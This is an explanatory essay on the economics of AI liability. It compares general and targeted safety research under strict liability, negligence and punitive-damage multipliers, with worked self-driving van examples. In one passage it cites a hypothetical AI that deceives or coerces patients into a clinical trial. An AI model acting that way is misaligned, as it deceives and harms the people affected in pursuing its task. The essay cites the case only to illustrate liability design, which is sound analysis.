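# Can a liability rule produce efficient AI safety research? General research versus research aimed at extreme risk

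## How liability is meant to make developers invest in safety

Liability law determines when a person or company that causes harm must pay for it. The payment compensates the victim, but economists are mostly interested in how the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. For artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether developers who must pay for the harm their systems do will carry out the right amount and the right kind of safety research.

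Whether a liability rule can produce efficient safety research depends on which risks the research lowers. The efficient choice leaves the largest total benefit after subtracting all harm and costs, whoever bears them. Liability can work for general research, which makes both small failures and disasters rarer, but it is not enough for targeted research, which lowers only the risk of a disaster. The economists Chen and Hua reached both results in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), a theoretical study of products such as self-driving vehicles. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, they added that regulation limiting extreme risk can perform better than liability.

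### Harm to strangers and strict liability

Suppose a delivery company buys an AI system to drive its vans. The company and the developer agree on a price that reflects their own interests, but a cyclist hit by one of the vans had no part in the deal. Economists call the cyclist's injury an external harm because it falls on someone outside the transaction. Unless the law intervenes, neither the buyer nor the seller has a financial reason to spend money on the cyclist's safety.

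Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Shavell's (2005) survey *Liability for Accidents* explains why this rule should produce the right level of safety. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm under strict liability pays for both its care and any harm, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and the level of care that minimizes its cost is the best one for society.

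Suppose the vans have a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 million of harm, and a better braking check would cut that chance to 5% at a cost of $30,000. The check is worth installing because it reduces expected harm from $100,000 to $50,000. A developer with no liability would lose $30,000 by installing it and gain nothing. Under strict liability, installing it lowers the developer's expected cost from $100,000 to $80,000, including the cost of the check, so the developer installs it. Strict liability would not lead the developer to add a second check that cost another $30,000 and cut the chance from 5% to 3%. This is the efficient result, because the second check would prevent only $20,000 of expected harm.

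This argument equates the firm's costs with society's costs, but it does not equate their benefits. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) point out in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that a developer under strict liability bears all the harm its product causes, while some of the benefits go to others, for instance when advances in one AI application help researchers in another field. Such a developer may do too little of a useful activity. This objection is serious for AI, though it applies more to how much AI firms build than to how safe they make their products.

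### Negligence, and what a court would need to know

Under the negligence rule, a developer pays damages only if it took less than reasonable care. If a court regards the braking check as reasonable care, a developer that installs it spends $30,000 and owes nothing for accidents that still happen, while one that leaves it out faces expected damages of $100,000. So the developer installs the check, and in theory negligence leads to the same care as strict liability.

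Under strict liability, as Shavell notes, a court only has to observe the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the firm actually did, so the standard of care can't include anything the court cannot observe. In an example from Shavell (2018), drivers under a negligence rule might often text at the wheel because they expect that nobody could prove it, while drivers who must pay for any harm they cause have a reason to stop. Negligence also leaves the remaining $50,000 of expected harm with the victims. Running vans therefore costs the firm less than it costs society, and the firm runs too many.

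Safety research is especially hard for a court to judge. To find that a developer did too little, a judge would need to know what further research would have discovered and what it would have cost. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, argue that courts have no direct information about how far safety technology ought to have advanced, and that manufacturers are better placed to decide. Buiten and colleagues give an example of a rare failure that does €1 million of harm. They suppose that the best achievable failure probability was 1% and the firm's actual probability was 5%. The firm's fault then accounts for four-fifths of the risk, so it should pay €800,000. A court would need both percentages to make this calculation, and it is hard to see who could supply them for a new AI system.

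In practice negligence is still the dominant rule, so the law applies strict liability somewhat less widely than the economic case for it would support. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Products are a partial exception, because a 1985 European Union directive made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. According to Geistfeld (2025), in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, US courts are only starting to address the prior question of whether software is a product or a service for these purposes.

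### Care in one use and research for every use

The simplest accident models deal with care that someone must repeat each time. A driver must check the mirror on every trip, and a remote supervisor who watches a van today must watch it again tomorrow. Guerra and colleagues treat research, by contrast, as a "durable precaution" that the developer pays for once and that lowers the risk in every later use. It lasts because people are unlikely to forget a safer algorithm once they find it.

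The amount of use matters much more for research than for care. A supervisor who costs ten cents a trip and prevents twenty cents of expected harm is worthwhile whether the system makes one trip or a billion. A research project that costs $2 million and lowers expected harm by one cent a trip is worthwhile only if the system will make more than 200 million trips. Guerra and colleagues use a formula in which expected harm is inversely proportional to research spending, so four times as much use justifies twice as much research, all else equal.

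Under the proposed rule, manufacturers pay for every accident in which neither the operator nor the victim was careless. A manufacturer then has reason to keep investing in safety research until the last dollar spent saves one dollar of expected injury costs, which is the efficient amount. Courts do not have to decide what the research budget should have been. The proof assumes, however, that the manufacturer always pays the whole loss.

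### Autonomy, ordinary loss and extreme risk

Autonomy is the share of a product's tasks that the AI does instead of the human user. A van that keeps itself in lane has much less autonomy than a driverless van. As autonomy rises, control passes from users to producers, and the case for holding producers liable becomes stronger. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes a similar finding in the economic literature that the more autonomous a system is, the less its operator can do to prevent harm.

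More autonomy can make an AI system safer or less safe. Buiten and colleagues expect AI to be generally safer than the alternatives, but they warn that a system that shares decisions with a person is safer only if the person supervises it properly. This can be difficult, as Galasso and Luo (2019) observe in *Punishing Robots*, because drivers may find it harder to concentrate and react quickly when they are not actively driving. Choosing how much autonomy to build in is therefore itself a safety decision, and Chen and Hua find that developers may choose too much.

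Ordinary loss (h) is harm to third parties from a single failure, small enough for the developer to pay in full, such as when the van hits a cyclist. Extreme risk is a small probability (q) of a harm (H) too large for the developer to pay in full, such as the harm from a faulty software update that sends thousands of vans through red lights on the same morning. The developer's ability to pay (W) is the most that victims could collect from it, counting its assets and insurance and subject to any legal cap.

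The difference is partly in size and partly in timing. Individual collisions are unpredictable, but they average out over a large fleet, so a developer can budget for them. Logue relies on this in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* when he argues that firms should pay for all physical injuries from AI regardless of fault. One of his conditions is that the remaining risk is "idiosyncratic and insurable". Failures that happen everywhere at once do not average out, and research on AI liability was slow to address them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* names only one earlier exception, a 2024 work by Weil.

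### The firm that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause, and so has no financial reason to care about the unpaid part. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, trace the first formal analyses to Summers in 1983, Landes and Posner in 1984 and Shavell in 1986. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might therefore make two mistakes. It might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never pay the billions, and it might then spend too little on running the plant safely.

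Suppose now that the developer in the braking check example can pay only $400,000 of the $1 million harm, and that the cost of the check does not reduce this amount.

| Rule and ability to pay | Expected cost without the check | Expected cost with the check | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $30,000 | Leaves it out |
| Strict liability, pays in full | $100,000 | $80,000 | Installs it |
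| Strict liability, pays at most $400,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | Leaves it out |
| Negligence, pays at most $400,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | Installs it |

The last row agrees with Shavell's analysis. Under strict liability, the check only halves the developer's chance of having to pay, so it is worth $30,000 only if the developer has at least $600,000 at stake. Under negligence, the check removes the liability altogether, so $300,000 is enough. Inability to pay therefore weakens the incentive less under a negligence rule. This advantage depends on a court knowing that the check was reasonable care. A court is much less likely to know this about a research programme than about brakes, so a negligence rule helps least with research, the kind of precaution that matters most here.

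The law can't solve the problem simply by raising damages for the disaster either. A judgment-proof firm already owes more than it has, so doubling the debt changes nothing. Higher damages can help with what Summers called the "disappearing defendant", an injurer whom victims may never manage to sue. If victims succeed half the time, doubling the damages restores the incentive. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, writers long treated these two situations as one. For a judgment-proof firm, extra damages can have an effect only on harms that the firm is able to pay for. Chen and Hua study damages of this kind, set above the actual harm for ordinary losses.

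Shavell's model, like the braking example, concerns precautions that make an accident less likely. For precautions that make an accident less harmful, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find an all-or-nothing result. If a firm can cheaply reduce the harm to an amount it can afford, it may take the full efficient precaution even though the original harm would have bankrupted it. If the reduced harm would still exceed its assets, the firm saves nothing by reducing it and so spends nothing on these precautions. The second case seems more likely for an AI disaster, since a developer that would be bankrupted by $500 billion of harm would also be bankrupted by $250 billion.

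### General and targeted research

General research, which Chen and Hua call balanced, lowers the probabilities of ordinary loss and extreme harm in the same proportion. Research that makes the driving software better at detecting its own mistakes before it acts would be general if, for example, it made single-van collisions and a fleet-wide failure each a fifth less likely. Targeted research lowers extreme risk and leaves ordinary loss unchanged. Research on an independent shutdown that stops the fleet only when many vans go wrong together would be targeted, because it would not prevent a single van from hitting a cyclist.

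A developer that pays for ordinary losses has a reason to do general research even if it disregards most of the cost of a disaster, because that research also reduces those payments. Targeted research doesn't reduce them, so its only financial reward is a lower chance of losing W, however much larger H may be.

All of this is theory, and it rests on premises that could be wrong. The first is that liability changes what developers research. Writers in Lawfare rely on this premise when they suggest that the threat of court judgments can push the developers of the most advanced AI towards safer practices. Galasso and Luo's model gives a reason to expect some effect, but the direction depends on the technology. In the model, a firm's effort on a new technology equals the extra profit it promises plus the liability it would save, so heavier liability encourages technologies that are safer than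 the current one and discourages riskier ones. Galasso and Luo describe the evidence on liability and innovation as scarce.

Another premise is that firms ignore harm they cannot pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* assumes this and calls direct liability ineffective for risks that nobody can insure. Real firms may have other reasons to prevent such harm. Galasso and Luo note that a lawsuit can damage a firm's reputation and take up staff time even when the firm is fully insured, and the people who run an AI company may want to avoid a catastrophe for non-financial reasons. Experiments can test how far people respond to losses that would fall on others.

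The two results also contrast sharply only if real safety research is either general or aimed at extreme risk. A project might well fall between the two, lowering extreme risk by half and ordinary loss by a tenth. How much a liability rule could achieve would then depend on where most of the developers' work falls in that range.

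## When one damages rule is enough: research that lowers all AI risk

A single damages rule works best for general research, which lowers all AI risk. Chen and Hua find that charging a developer more than the actual harm for each ordinary loss can then induce efficient research, even if the developer could never pay for a disaster.

### Chen and Hua's setting

Yongmin Chen, of the University of Colorado Boulder, and Xinyu Hua, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studied the economics of product liability before they turned to AI. Hua lists three earlier papers with Chen on product liability, the first from 2012. In their AI model, an AI and a human user operate a product together. Either can make a mistake that harms a third party, but only the AI may also create extreme risk.

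In the model, autonomy and research spending are both chosen rather than fixed. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, also assume that the manufacturer can invest to increase autonomy.

In both the 2024 and 2026 versions of the paper, a well-designed rule produces efficient levels of autonomy and research if the research is balanced. For a seminar in November 2024, Chen and Hua added that the best damages for harm caused by the AI differ from those for harm caused by the human user, even when the losses are identical.

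### Charging for disasters through small accidents

A simplified model shows how such a rule can work. In the model, a van that always drives itself has a yearly probability p of causing an ordinary loss h and a yearly probability q of causing a disaster with harm H. Society's expected harm is ph + qH. The developer pays damages L for an ordinary loss and can pay at most W after a disaster, so it expects to pay pL + qW.

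If L equals h, the developer's bill is too small by q(H − W), the part of the disaster that nobody can collect. Higher damages for the disaster can't close this gap, but the developer can still pay more after an ordinary loss. Setting the two bills equal gives the right amount:

pL + qW = ph + qH

L = h + (q/p)(H − W)

For example, let p be 1%, h $100,000, q one in a million, H $10 billion and W $1 billion. On average there are then 10,000 ordinary losses for every disaster, and each disaster leaves $9 billion unpaid. Dividing that $9 billion among the 10,000 ordinary losses adds $900,000 to each. With the $100,000 of actual harm, L is $1 million, a damages multiple of ten.

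The usual economic argument for damages above the actual harm is that some injurers escape liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award such damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Craswell, in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls the usual calculation, which divides the harm by the chance of punishment, the "multiplier principle".

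This reasoning doesn't quite fit the van developer, which is always liable for hitting a cyclist but escapes most of the liability for a different event, the disaster. On a strict reading, Polinsky and Shavell's test would therefore leave damages for the cyclist at $100,000. The case for raising them to $1 million depends on a connection between the two events. If only one victim in four sued, the multiplier principle would also apply, and L would have to be $4 million.

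Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, reached a very similar rule from the legal side. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages that "pull forward" the expected cost of catastrophes that could not feasibly be compensated. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining. Those patients fall ill and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a system that would do this might have done something far worse.

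Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive part of each award:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, CP is this victim's actual harm, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer can compensate. The last fraction compares how closely this kind of accident is tied to the catastrophic risk with how closely accidents in general are. For the van, N is $9,000 a year if it counts only the unpaid part of the disaster, CT is $1,000 and CP is $100,000. With only one kind of accident, the last fraction is one, so S is $900,000, the same addition as before.

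### A worked example

What the developer would do depends on the alternatives. Suppose full autonomy is worth $3,000 a year to the user of each van, leaving accidents aside. If a human drives instead, mistakes cause $5,000 of expected harm a year, for which the user is liable. A general research programme costing $2,000 per van per year would halve both p and q. Assume also that the developer can charge the AI's full value to the user, including the damages the user no longer has to pay.

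Without research, the self-driving van causes $1,000 of expected ordinary loss and $10,000 of expected disaster harm. Its benefit is $3,000, so its social value is −$8,000. With research, the expected harm falls to $5,500 and the research programme costs $2,000, so the social value is −$4,500. Human driving gives −$5,000. Full autonomy with research is therefore the efficient choice, by a margin of $500 over human driving. These totals leave out the basic value of having a van, which is the same in every case, so the van may still be worth running even though they are negative.

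The next table gives the value to the developer and the user together at different levels of damages, and the result for society.

| Damages for an ordinary loss | AI without research | AI with research | Human driver | Choice | Social value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h ($100,000) | $1,000 | $0 | −$5,000 | AI without research | −$8,000 |
| 5h ($500,000) | −$3,000 | −$2,000 | −$5,000 | AI with research | −$4,500 |
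| 10h ($1 million) | −$8,000 | −$4,500 | −$5,000 | AI with research | −$4,500 |
| 12h ($1.2 million) | −$10,000 | −$5,500 | −$5,000 | Human driver | −$5,000 |

With ordinary compensation, the developer expects to pay $1,000 for small accidents and $1,000 for the disaster. Research would halve these payments, but the programme costs more than that would save. The developer therefore deploys the AI without research, which is the worst of the three outcomes for society and $3,000 worse than human driving.

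When damages are ten times the harm, the developer expects to pay $10,000 for small accidents and $1,000 for the disaster, which equals the harm the van causes. Research now saves the developer $5,500, so the developer does it. The developer also deploys the AI, because its total of −$4,500 is better than the −$5,000 from human driving. The three options' entries in that row all equal their social values, so the developer's choice is efficient.

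In this example, any multiple between three and eleven leads to the same choice as ten, because there is only one research programme and the developer must either carry it out in full or skip it. Below three, the developer skips the research, and above eleven, it has a human drive instead. A real developer can adjust its research budget and product in many small steps, so a wrong multiple would usually distort some of its decisions. Still, the example suggests that an approximate multiple could help a good deal.

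### Too much autonomy

Under ordinary compensation, the van developer does too little research and hands too much of the driving to the AI. It would hand over too much driving even if no useful research existed. The AI would cause $11,000 of harm, compared with $5,000 from a human driver, for a benefit of only $3,000, and the developer would still deploy it.

With research included, replacing the human driver is efficient only if autonomy is worth more than $2,500 a year to the user. A developer that pays only h for each ordinary loss would replace the driver even if the user would have paid $2,000 to avoid autonomy, because the AI's expected damages are $3,000 lower than the human's. With L at ten times h, the developer's threshold is $2,500, the same as society's.

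The same issue arises for each task a partly autonomous product performs. If the van drives itself on motorways and leaves city streets to a human, the developer compares the AI with a human driver on each type of road. If the AI's risks of ordinary accidents and of disaster both rise in proportion to the share of the driving it does, the same L gives the right comparison for every task. If city driving added far more disaster risk per ordinary accident than motorway driving did, no single L would be right for both.

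Higher damages make each accident more expensive for the developer, which gives it more reason to research how to prevent accidents. But they also lead the developer to use the AI less, and research is worth less when fewer vans benefit from it. Chen and Hua find that raising damages above the actual harm can make society better off even when research falls.

Higher damages can reduce safety research and still benefit society when the best precaution is to use less AI. Suppose human driving causes only $2,000 of expected harm and the research costs $900. With damages of h, the research saves the developer $1,000, so the developer does it and deploys the AI. The social value is −$3,400, compared with −$2,000 for human driving. With damages of ten times h, the developer keeps the human driver, so it has no use for the research. Research spending falls from $900 to zero, and society gains $1,400.

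### Why research must lower both risks by the same percentage

One damages figure has to correct both the choice between the AI and a human and decisions about research. The formula for L makes the total bill right, which is enough for the first choice. For research, the amount by which it reduces the bill must also be right.

Suppose that a programme lowers p by a fraction a and q by a fraction b. Society saves aph + bqH. The developer saves apL + bqW. Substituting the formula for L and subtracting one from the other gives the error in the developer's incentive:

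developer's saving − society's saving = (a − b) × q(H − W)

As long as some of the disaster's cost remains unpaid, the error is zero only if a equals b. General research meets this equal-percentage condition by definition, though the absolute reductions can be very different. In the example, halving p lowers it by half a percentage point and halving q lowers it by one in two million, but the developer's saving of $5,500 still equals society's.

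If a developer can vary its research budget continuously, the percentages have to match for the last dollar of research at the efficient level. Matching at every level is more convenient because q/p then never changes, so a court could set L once without asking how much research the developer had done. This would preserve the main advantage of strict liability.

When a is smaller than b, as in targeted research, the developer's reward is too small. The opposite error, rewarding the developer too much, gets less attention and can do serious damage. A programme that costs $1,500 and halves ordinary losses without affecting disasters, such as better padding on the front of the van, saves society $500, so it is a waste of money. With damages of ten times h, it saves the developer $5,000. If no other research is available, the developer pays for the padding and deploys the AI, since its own total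 rises to −$4,500. The social value is −$9,000, lower than the −$8,000 under ordinary compensation.

High damages here encourage the developer to make the product look safe at little cost. Commenting on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could push companies to eliminate "warning shots", the smaller failures that reveal a larger danger, without reducing the catastrophic risk much. In response, Weil puts a lot of weight on how closely each kind of accident is tied to that risk.

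This is the purpose of the last fraction in Weil's formula. E stands for elasticity, the percentage fall in catastrophic risk that comes with each 1% fall in a given kind of harm. If precautions that halve a victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they lower the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

Suppose that half of the van accidents come from dirty sensors, with an elasticity of 0.2, and half from software that ignores instructions to stop, with an elasticity of one, so the average is 0.6. Weil's formula then adds $300,000 to the damages for a sensor accident and $1.5 million to those for a software accident. The average addition is still $900,000, so the developer's total bill is unchanged, but its added incentive to prevent a software accident is now five times its added incentive to prevent a sensor accident. This is a clear improvement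 on charging the same for every accident.

The fraction only moves damages from one kind of accident to another. If every kind had an elasticity of 0.2, each would equal the average and the addition would be $900,000 for all of them, the same as if every elasticity were one. As another safeguard, Weil would estimate N and CT separately for each defendant. The padding would lower CT but not N, so the punitive damages in each remaining case would rise and their total would not fall. A developer that lowered N would pay less even if its small accidents continued. In principle this removes the need for equal percentages, but the court would have to measure each developer's disaster risk after its research, which is much harder than applying one fixed multiple.

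### Why the AI's maker pays more than the user

Under the efficient rule, a user who hits a cyclist pays $100,000, and a developer whose AI causes the same injury pays $1 million. Both pay whether or not they were careless. At first glance, the difference looks like a penalty on machines.

The difference comes from the disaster risk. In this model, a human driver's mistakes cause only ordinary losses. The $5,000 of expected harm might be a 5% chance of a $100,000 accident, and a user who pays $100,000 each time bears all of it. The AI's accidents come from the same system that could send the whole fleet through red lights, so its developer pays $100,000 for the harm to the cyclist and another $900,000 towards a possible disaster whose damages it could not afford.

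Charging both of them ten times the harm would bring back the excessive autonomy. Suppose that human driving causes $4,000 of expected harm, slightly better than the −$4,500 from the AI with research. A user liable for ten times the harm would expect to pay $40,000 for driving the van, and would let the AI drive instead. Charging both of them only h would also favour the AI, for the reason already given. The comparison is right only when each side bears the full harm it causes.

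When damages for the same loss depend on who was in control, it is important to establish who that was. Some existing law already makes liability depend on control, though not the amount of damages. According to the think tank interface, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge" from criminal liability for harm the vehicle causes in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead for offences that result from how the vehicle drives.

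With $900,000 depending on what the vehicle's log shows, a developer might design the van to return control to the human a second before a collision. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan 2026) studies a related problem in medicine, where developers can design both the AI's recommendations and the record on which their future liability depends. In Chan's analysis, the best liability rule depends on the incentives that the available record can support. For vans, a court could treat the last few seconds before a crash as the AI's responsibility, whoever was nominally driving. It is harder to see an equivalent rule when an AI drafts a document and a human then edits and approves it.

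### What courts would need to know

A court applying this rule needs to know q/p, the expected number of disasters per ordinary loss. It can use accident records to estimate p but not q, because the disaster has probably never happened.

The right multiple is very sensitive to the estimate of q. It is 1.9 if q is one in ten million instead of one in a million, and 91 if q is one in 100,000. If a court mistakenly used the lower estimate, the developer in the example would deploy without research, and society would lose $3,500 per van per year compared with the efficient choice. If the court mistakenly used the higher estimate, the developer would return to human driving, and the loss would be $500. Underestimating q is worse in this example, but overestimating it would be worse for an AI whose benefits were much larger than its risks.

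In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil expects opposing experts to testify about the risk and juries to choose a figure, as they already do for pain and suffering. He admits that people who study AI safety disagree deeply about how likely a catastrophe is. But a developer decides on research before any trial, so it responds to the damages it expects on average. If the correct award were $1 million, and half of juries awarded $500,000 and the other half $1.5 million, the average would still be correct and so would the incentive.

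This is a good answer to random error by individual juries. It doesn't help much if the experts are all wrong in the same direction, because the awards would then all be too high or all be too low. That seems quite possible for a risk with no accident data. AXRP's interview with Weil covers this only as a condition that juries must not lean systematically to one side.

The jury also has to estimate only the risk from the developer's own system, not the chance that AI in general causes a catastrophe. According to Weil, the relevant probability is what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system. By the time of the trial, the company has probably withdrawn the product, so the remaining risk may be close to zero, but this should not reduce the damages. The jury can consider anything the accident reveals about what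 the developer knew or should have known.

Weil suggests using tests of AI models to help with the estimate. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, testers would estimate the probability that it is capable of doing so and the probability that it would if capable. Multiplying the two gives the probability for that route, and adding up the expected harm over all the routes gives a figure for N. Weil describes this as a lower bound because the testers may not have thought of every route. Damages based on it would therefore tend to be too low, which was the worse error in the van example.

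### What the developer must be able to pay

The rule also requires a developer that can pay L, which is not especially hard for the van developer. A fleet of 10,000 vans would have about 100 ordinary losses a year before any research. At $1 million each, damages would total $100 million a year, which the developer could recover through its prices. If it had to use up its assets instead, W would fall and the shortfall after a disaster would grow.

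In the example, lowering W raises the multiple much less than enlarging the disaster does. Trout (2024), who proposes a government indemnification programme for AI developers, describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem" in which few if any parties could be held accountable after a catastrophe. Setting W to zero raises the multiple only from ten to eleven, because the developer could already pay only a tenth of the $10 billion. Doubling the disaster to $20 billion, with W unchanged, raises the multiple from ten to twenty.

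Rare warnings are a more serious problem. The formula for L divides the unpaid harm among the ordinary losses, so the developer must pay more for each one when there are fewer of them. If ordinary losses had a probability of one in 100,000 instead of 1%, there would be only ten for every disaster, and L would be about $900 million, nearly everything the developer has. With fewer than about nine ordinary losses per disaster, L would exceed W and the developer would be judgment-proof for small accidents too. Weil, writing for the legal research institute LawAI, acknowledges that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

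Very large disasters cause the same difficulty even when warnings are common. For a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, Weil would have the developer pay a millionth of the value of human extinction, spread across the cases it can compensate. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, at the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use, that is $80 billion. A developer with $1 billion could not pay that sum however many cases the courts divided it among, so it would again have a reason to disregard most of the harm, this time because of the damages meant to correct its incentives.

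## Why the same rule fails for research aimed at extreme risk

Under the damages rule in the van example, the developer pays for disasters through the damages it owes for small accidents, so the rule fully rewards research only if that research also prevents small accidents. Research aimed at extreme risk prevents no small accidents, and Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot achieve full efficiency for this kind of research.

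### Why higher damages do not help

Suppose research on an independent shutdown system for the whole fleet costs $1,500 per van per year and cuts q, the probability of a disaster, from one in a million to one in two million. The disaster would still do $10 billion of harm, of which the developer could pay only $1 billion.

The developer expects to pay pL + qW without the research and pL + ½qW with it. The research therefore saves the developer ½qW, which does not depend on L, and saves society ½qH. In the example, the research is worth $5,000 to society and $500 to the developer, so the developer would lose a net $1,000 by doing it, whatever the damages for hitting a cyclist.

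| Damages for an ordinary loss | AI without research | AI with targeted research | Human driver | Developer's choice | Social value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h ($100,000) | $1,000 | $0 | −$5,000 | AI without research | −$8,000 |
| 5h ($500,000) | −$3,000 | −$4,000 | −$5,000 | AI without research | −$8,000 |
| 10h ($1 million) | −$8,000 | −$9,000 | −$5,000 | Human driver | −$5,000 |

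The efficient choice is to do the research and then deploy the AI, for a social value of −$4,500, but no level of L makes the developer choose this. Once L exceeds seven times h, the developer goes back to a human driver. Social value then rises from −$8,000 to −$5,000, which is still $500 below the efficient level.

The developer would do the research if it had more to lose in the disaster itself. W would have to be $3 billion instead of $1 billion, but not the full $10 billion, since halving a one-in-a-million chance of losing $3 billion is worth $1,500.

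A developer that can vary its research budget in small steps will usually do some targeted research, but too little. If the probability of disaster is inversely proportional to research spending, as in Guerra and colleagues' formula for expected harm, the best budget is proportional to the square root of the amount at stake. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm therefore spends about 32% of the efficient amount, if the amount of driving stays the same.

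### The best that damages can do

When the efficient result is unattainable, economists look for the second best, the best result available with the tools at hand. If the developer will never do the $1,500 programme, the most L can do is make it deploy the unimproved AI only where that is worthwhile. Setting L at ten times h does this, because the developer then deploys only if autonomy is worth more than $6,000 a year to the user. Society gains from deployment above the same threshold, since the AI causes $11,000 of harm and the driver it replaces causes $5,000.

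With the research done, deployment would be efficient for any AI worth at least $2,500. An AI worth between $2,500 and $6,000 therefore stays out of use when it should be made safer and deployed. The van's AI, at $3,000, is near the bottom of this range, so the loss is only $500. Under the same rule, an AI worth $10,000 would be deployed without the research, at a loss of $3,500 per van per year. The loss from liability's failure is largest for the most useful systems, for which keeping the human driver is a poor substitute for making the AI safer.

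When the developer can adjust both its research budget and the share of the driving the AI does, damages, L, still have no direct effect on targeted research. Higher damages do reduce that research indirectly, because they lead the developer to use the AI less.

Under the same inverse formula, halving the AI's share of the driving cuts research by 29%. The chance of a disaster then also falls by only 29%, because the driving that remains is more dangerous. For small changes, 1% less driving means about 0.5% less research and 0.5% less disaster risk. Each unit of driving given up therefore saves society ½qH in expected harm and ½qW in research spending, while it saves the developer qW. The developer's incentive to cut back is too small by ½q(H − W), and the best damages are

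L = h + ½(q/p)(H − W)

The addition is half as large as the one for general research. If q is one in a million at the developer's chosen budget, L is $550,000, a multiple of 5.5 instead of ten. The addition is exactly half only because of the formula used for research. If research hardly responded to how much the AI was used, the addition would be close to the full amount. Raising L up to its best level benefits society even though targeted research falls, which is the pattern Chen and Hua found.

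### Paying for the wrong research

The high damages that made wasteful padding profitable can also draw a developer away from better research. Suppose it has one research team, which can either halve ordinary collision losses, saving society $500, or halve the risk of disaster, saving society $5,000.

If L equals h, the developer saves $500 from either project, so it has no financial reason to prefer the one that is ten times as valuable to society. If L is ten times h, it saves $5,000 from the collision research and $500 from the disaster research. It would then spend $2,000 on collision research worth $500 to society, but turn down the $1,500 disaster programme worth $5,000.

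The developer's rewards for the two projects are in the right proportion only if it bears the same share of both kinds of loss. It bears a tenth of a disaster, so it would have to bear a tenth of an ordinary loss, which would make L $10,000. But limiting autonomy requires L to be well above $100,000, so no single value of L meets both requirements. At $10,000, the developer would also have too little reason to do either kind of research.

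Economists who study pay know this difficulty. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses schools that pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which are much harder to measure. In the van example, ordinary losses correspond to the test scores because they are frequent and a court can count them, while nobody can count disasters that did not happen.

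The model also shows when a reward for one task will harm another. If the agent is indifferent to risk and earns nothing for the unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured task is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction, which comes from the agent's costs, is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an hour of collision research is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of disaster research worth $150 an hour. The best reward for collision research is then $25 an hour. If it displaced a full hour, the best reward would be negative, even though collision research is useful in itself.

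When the two tasks have independent costs, the fraction is zero and the problem disappears. For example, a developer can buy better padding from a supplier without taking anyone off the shutdown project. The tasks can also help each other. A simulator built to study collisions might make it cheaper to study failures of the whole fleet, in which case higher damages for collisions would increase targeted research. The two kinds of research probably compete when both need the same few specialists, but this depends on how a developer organises its work, so the theory can't settle it.

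Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a more extreme result. They consider a building contractor whose timeliness is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is not. If attention to detail is essential and both draw on the same limited attention, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The comparison with the contractor is a reason to be careful with very high multiples, but it doesn't show that developers should pay nothing for ordinary losses. The fixed fee works because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the customer prefers. A company's staff may feel this way about preventing a disaster, but its owners may not. Damages also discourage excessive autonomy, which has no equivalent in the contractor's case.

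Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. The theory predicts this, because employees can work under weaker sales incentives. The finding is evidence that businesses take the measurement problem seriously, though selling components is very different from safety research.

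*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes any performance measure by its risk, which is the part that depends on luck, and its distortion, which is the degree to which it rewards the wrong things. For a large fleet, ordinary losses are a low-risk but badly distorted measure of total safety.

The distortion can be measured as the angle between two arrows, one representing the value to society of the same percentage reduction in each risk and the other representing the developer's reward. At zero degrees the reward points in exactly the right direction, and at 90 degrees it is useless. The angle is 39 degrees when L equals h and 79 degrees when L is ten times h. In the simplest multitask model, where the two tasks have separate costs that rise with the square of effort, even the best-sized reward achieves only 60% of the possible gain from research at 39 degrees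 and 4% at 79 degrees.

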